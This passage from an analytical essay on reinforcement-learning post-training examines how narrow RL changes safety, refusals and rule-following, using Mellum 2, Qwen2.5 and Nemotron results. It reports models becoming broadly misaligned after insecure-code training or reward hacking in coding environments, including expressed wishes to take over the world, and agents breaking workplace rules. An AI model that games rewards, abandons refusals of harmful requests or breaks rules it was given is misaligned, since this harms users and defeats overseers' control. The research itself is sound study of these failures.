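The ratio also leaves out the strength of the KL penalty, which limits how much training changes the model. DeepSeek-AI found that different domains benefit from different strengths, and that math can improve with a weak penalty or none. Math, which gets some of the heaviest training, may therefore also have the loosest limit.

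DeepSeek-AI also trained a variant, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, using only reasoning data in reinforcement learning. Comparing its advice with the standard version's could help settle the dispute. This would be a fairly direct test of what behavior the other tasks preserve, although the variant also had a weaker length penalty and extra training on mathematical proofs.

### Mellum 2 before and after reinforcement learning

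JetBrains included refusals and other safe responses in Mellum 2's SFT data, but it used no safety domain in reinforcement learning and set the KL penalty to zero. Kojic and colleagues tested both versions of the model before and after reinforcement learning, using GPT-5.2 to judge the safety tests. HarmBench measures how often a model gives a harmful answer to a harmful request. XSTest measures how often it answers safe requests, many of which sound dangerous.

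| Test | Instruct, before | Instruct, after | Thinking, before | Thinking, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, harmful answers (lower is better) | 8.4 | 23.1 | 12.2 | 20.6 |
| XSTest, safe requests answered | 78.3 | 81.2 | 90.8 | 89.6 |
| BS-Bench, false premises detected | 24.0 | 18.0 | 14.0 | 15.0 |
| MixEval, general questions | 62.9 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 66.9 |
| Wins over an older Qwen model, JetBrains's own prompts | 66.7 | 68.1 | 64.4 | 69.5 |

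The Instruct model's rate of harmful answers almost tripled, while its other conversational scores changed much less. A reader who saw only the last two rows would conclude that training had preserved its chat behavior.

The Instruct model's two safety results fit a general decline in refusing. Before reinforcement learning, 91.6% of its HarmBench answers were not harmful. The share of harmful answers then rose by 14.7 points, which is 16% of that figure. The model had also failed to answer 21.7% of the safe requests in XSTest. The share it answered then rose by 2.9 points, which is 13% of that figure. The model seems to have lost a similar fraction of its refusals in both cases, but the change was much larger on harmful requests because it had been refusing far more of them. The Thinking model doesn't fit this pattern, because it gave more harmful answers but answered slightly fewer safe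 requests.

Kojic and colleagues attribute the regression to preference optimization's known tendency to relax refusals. That explanation fits this stage poorly, because the stage trained on verifiable rewards and used no preference model. A more likely cause is that every prompt contained a task and a refusal could never earn the reward. If the SFT model sometimes refused harmless requests, such as security tasks in the coding data, training would have made refusals less likely. JetBrains similarly takes the low BS-Bench scores as a sign that its training favors compliance over challenging the user.

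Each comparison uses the same model, tests and judge before and after reinforcement learning, so the change very probably arose during that training. Missing safety data is a plausible explanation, but JetBrains did not test it by training a second version with safety prompts. A training mix without a safety category doesn't always have this effect. Olmo 3.1 became safer during its long extension, although its chat data may have contained some safety prompts.

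The Thinking model's rate of harmful answers rose by 8.4 points in only 100 steps. This suggests that reinforcement learning can affect behavior outside its tasks even when it is a small part of training.

### Safety tests on six math and code runs

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025), a study from Amazon and Duke University, reached a more reassuring conclusion. The researchers compared Qwen2.5 models before and after reinforcement learning on math or code. They trained three of the models themselves and took the other three from public releases. They also tested two models that other groups had trained on math with SFT.

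The test used 1,418 harmful prompts from five collections, and a classifier labeled each response harmful or not. The researchers used no system message and added "Let's think step by step" to each prompt, as in their math training. On average, the share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by about 25 points after supervised fine-tuning.

The results differ between the models, which the average does not show. The table below weights the study's results for each collection by the number of prompts it contains, which reproduces both published averages.

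| Starting model | Training | Harmful before | Harmful after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL on math, REINFORCE++ | 59.8% | 39.4% | −20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL on math, GRPO | 59.8% | 51.0% | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL on math | 26.0% | 28.6% | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on code | 14.5% | 15.2% | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on math | 14.5% | 16.9% | +2.3 |
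| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL on math | 9.8% | 13.8% | +4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT, OpenThinker | 9.8% | 25.0% | +15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT, s1.1 | 9.8% | 44.1% | +34.3 |

The whole improvement comes from two runs on a math model that had given harmful responses to most of the prompts. In the other four runs, the rate of harmful responses rose by an average of 2.4 points. The three runs that started from a model already trained for chat matter most for whether a model retains its values, and all three made the model slightly less safe. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the rise came almost entirely from BeaverTails, the largest collection, where harmful responses went from 9.9% to 15.7%.

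These increases are still small compared with those after SFT. But the SFT models came from different groups and used different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the training method. Cho and colleagues conclude that verifiable rewards protect safety, but Mellum 2's rewards were verifiable too, and its harmful answers rose much more. One difference is the KL penalty, which Cho and colleagues used in their own runs and JetBrains omitted for Mellum 2. Cho and colleagues also used early stopping and a small set of math problems, while JetBrains used a much broader mix. Omitting the penalty is now common in reasoning recipes, according to *Lecture 10* of the teaching material for Lambert's RLHF Book.

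Cho and colleagues also offer a proof. They divide a model's possible responses to a prompt into types, each with its own rate of success g and its own rate of safety. For training with a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible model gives each type a probability proportional to

old probability × exp(g ÷ β)

Training makes the types of response that succeed at the task more likely. If success and safety are statistically independent for a given prompt, this shift doesn't change the average safety of the responses.

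The proof does not cover the kind of spillover in dispute. The reward and the KL penalty in the objective apply only to training prompts. If those prompts are all math problems, the objective does not constrain how the model answers a request for help with a crime. In a real network, the same weights produce the answers to both kinds of prompt, so training on math can also change how the model responds to the crime request.

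The paper also gives an upper limit on how much safety can change when success and safety are related, but this limit can be too loose to help. It is the square root of the χ² divergence, another measure of the distance between the old and new probabilities. With β at 0.0001, as in the 7-billion-parameter runs, the optimal model would put almost all its probability on correct answers. For a problem the model used to solve with probability p, the divergence would be 1/p − 1. If p is 0.5, the limit is √1 = 1, which allows safety to change from 0% to 100%. Real runs stop well short of this optimum, so their effect on safety depends on how far training actually moves the model.

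### Why reinforcement learning tends to forget less

*RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), studies how far training moves a model. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on math, science questions or tool use, using the same prompts for SFT and GRPO. The GRPO reward was binary, right or wrong, with no KL penalty. They repeated this with dozens of settings to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. They measured forgetting on six tests of other abilities, including general knowledge, programming and instruction following.

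After reinforcement learning, scores on the other tests stayed nearly the same. After SFT they fell, most sharply when the new task was math.

The researchers explain the difference with a small image experiment. A network receives an image of a handwritten digit and has to classify it as even or odd by naming any digit of the same parity. Suppose that for an image of a 4 it gives "4" a probability of 50%, "8" 30% and the odd digits 20%. Reinforcement learning rewards both even answers, so the network can learn the task by moving only the 20% from the odd digits to the even ones. SFT with "8" as the only accepted label also produces a correct network, but it has to move 70% of the probability, much more than the task requires.

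In this experiment, the KL divergence from the original network, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect fit), compared with 0.71 for the language models. The training method affected forgetting only through this divergence. SFT on labels chosen to keep the divergence as small as possible caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, and SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning did about as well as that model. Training on the model's own responses preserved more of its earlier skills, whether or not the method also penalized wrong answers.

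These results are the best experimental support for the claim that reinforcement learning leaves other abilities alone. The experiments vary the method but keep the starting model and prompts fixed, so the advantage comes from the method rather than from a protective task in the mix. The results also imply that a model should still lose other abilities if reinforcement learning moves it far enough from its starting point, as happened in some Tülu 3 runs. This may help explain the regressions NVIDIA reported after training on a single environment.

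None of the six tests measures refusals, advice or moral judgment, so steady scores on them don't rule out changes in those behaviors. In Mellum 2, for example, refusals declined while most scores held steady or rose.

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that training changed only 5% to 30% of the parameters in ten language models. This held for seven algorithms, including DPO. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same range, whereas SFT changed about 85% to 95% of the weights.

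These results do not show that the model's values lie in the parameters that training left unchanged, or that the changed parameters are the ones for math. Even 5% of an 8-billion-parameter model is 400 million parameters. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes were spread across nearly all of the model's weight matrices. Most of the updates were also nearly full-rank, meaning that they could alter a matrix's response to almost any direction of input. Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether the size and sparsity of weight changes predicted forgetting, and neither did so consistently.

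### When a coding task teaches something about character

The clearest cases of narrow training with broad effects involve tasks that reward bad behavior. In experiments that Marks and colleagues review, researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests. The model then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world, though neither idea appeared in the training data. Training a model to give wrong answers to medical questions had similar effects.

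Inoculation prompting can prevent this by changing only the request. When researchers kept the insecure code almost identical but rewrote the prompts to ask for it, the model no longer became broadly misaligned, so the subject of the training can't account for the difference. Marks and colleagues attribute it to what the examples imply about the assistant. An assistant that secretly adds a security flaw is probably malicious or careless, while one that adds a flaw on request is following instructions.

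Those experiments used fine-tuning on fixed examples. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported a comparable effect from reinforcement learning. A model that learned to exploit flaws in how coding environments were scored became misaligned more broadly. The flawed reward explains this better than the coding tasks do, because a model that earned the same rewards by solving the problems would have had no cheating to generalize from.

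This makes any inference from a domain's share of the mix less reliable. Two recipes could each devote 22% of their prompts to code and teach opposite behavior if one of them lets the model earn rewards by cheating. Xiaomi and Huawei Cloud found that such flaws are hard to avoid, and a table of prompt counts wouldn't show them.

Post-training optimizes the assistant's replies, but another experiment by Marks and colleagues shows that it can also affect how a model predicts a user's words. They wrote the start of a user's message in which a coin flip decides between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and a harmful one, and had the model predict how the coin landed. In one example, it chose the outcome leading to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other 1% of the time. The result held across 50 variants, while the pretrained version of the model usually gave both outcomes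 about equal odds. The comparison covers all of Claude's post-training, so it can't separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of SFT or identify which data caused the result.

### What carries over between agent environments

Agent training offers a cleaner test of the task mix, because researchers can train the same model in one environment at a time. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this with two Qwen2.5 models and five environments: shopping on a simulated website (WebShop), answering questions with a search engine (SearchQA), crafting items in a game (TextCraft), household chores described in text (ALFWorld) and moving through a grid (BabyAI). These are the success scores for the 7-billion-parameter model:

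| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Scores rose by 15 to 65 points in the environment used for training but by an average of only 3.4 points in the others. For the smaller model, the average gain in the other environments was 3.3 points. Across both models, 12 of the 40 scores in the other environments fell, but most changes there were modest.

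The largest loss was on WebShop, where the BabyAI-trained model's score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the model came to depend on this list, which WebShop does not provide. But the 3-billion-parameter model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training, so the effect of an environment also depends on the model.

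Skills carried over best between similar tasks. Training on SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score by 18.5 points, partly because the model learned to write focused search queries instead of pasting in the whole request.

Xi and colleagues also trained models in one environment after another. A model trained on WebShop and then on TextCraft scored 86.3 on WebShop, compared with 86.5 before the TextCraft training. Training on all five environments in sequence gave about the same results as mixing them, though the model forgot some of what it had learned on ALFWorld and SearchQA. This agrees with *RL's Razor* and suggests that reinforcement learning can preserve a learned skill even when the current tasks don't reward it. Performance dropped more often in environments the model had not been trained on. For example, training on BabyAI after TextCraft lowered the WebShop score from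 38.3 to 23.0.

All these scores measure task success. Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, also measured whether agents broke rules while working. They work at Surge AI, which builds training data, and trained the NVIDIA model on five Surge datasets, one per run. Every run started from the same model and followed the same basic recipe, with no SFT and no KL penalty. Each trained a small set of added weights and left the original ones fixed.

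Two of the runs are especially useful to compare. In one, the model answered questions about PDF documents and received more reward for each correct detail, with a bonus for getting all of them right. In the other, it did office work in a simulated company. Its reward was the share of requirements it met, but a forbidden change or an unrequested side effect reduced the reward to zero or below.

Mehta and Chen tested both models on AutomationBench, a set of 600 office tasks made by another group. They compared each with the original model running on the same system, so the two baselines differ slightly.

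| Training | Tasks passed, before | Tasks passed, after | Tasks with a broken rule, before | Tasks with a broken rule, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document questions | 13.5% | 21.5% | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Office work with penalties | 14.8% | 27.5% | 37.3% | 32.5% |

The document training made the model better at a kind of work it had never practiced, but also more likely to break the rules of that work. Its habit of looking up values carried over, so it found the right spreadsheet more often. But in 56.8% of tasks it opened neither the inbox nor the company chat, where many of the rules were, compared with 41.2% after the office training.

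In one task, the model had to send account statements to clients according to the company's standard policy. The original model never looked for the policy in the inbox and sent two statements, one to a client whose balance was below the minimum. After the office training, the model read the policy first and sent only the correct statement.

The penalty for forbidden changes in the office tasks is the most likely reason that office training reduced rule-breaking while document training increased it. The two datasets also differ in their tools and subject matter, so the experiment doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. Training on the same office tasks without the penalty would isolate it. Completing more tasks also gives an agent more chances to break a rule, which could explain part of the increase after document training. But the office-trained model completed even more tasks and broke fewer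 rules.
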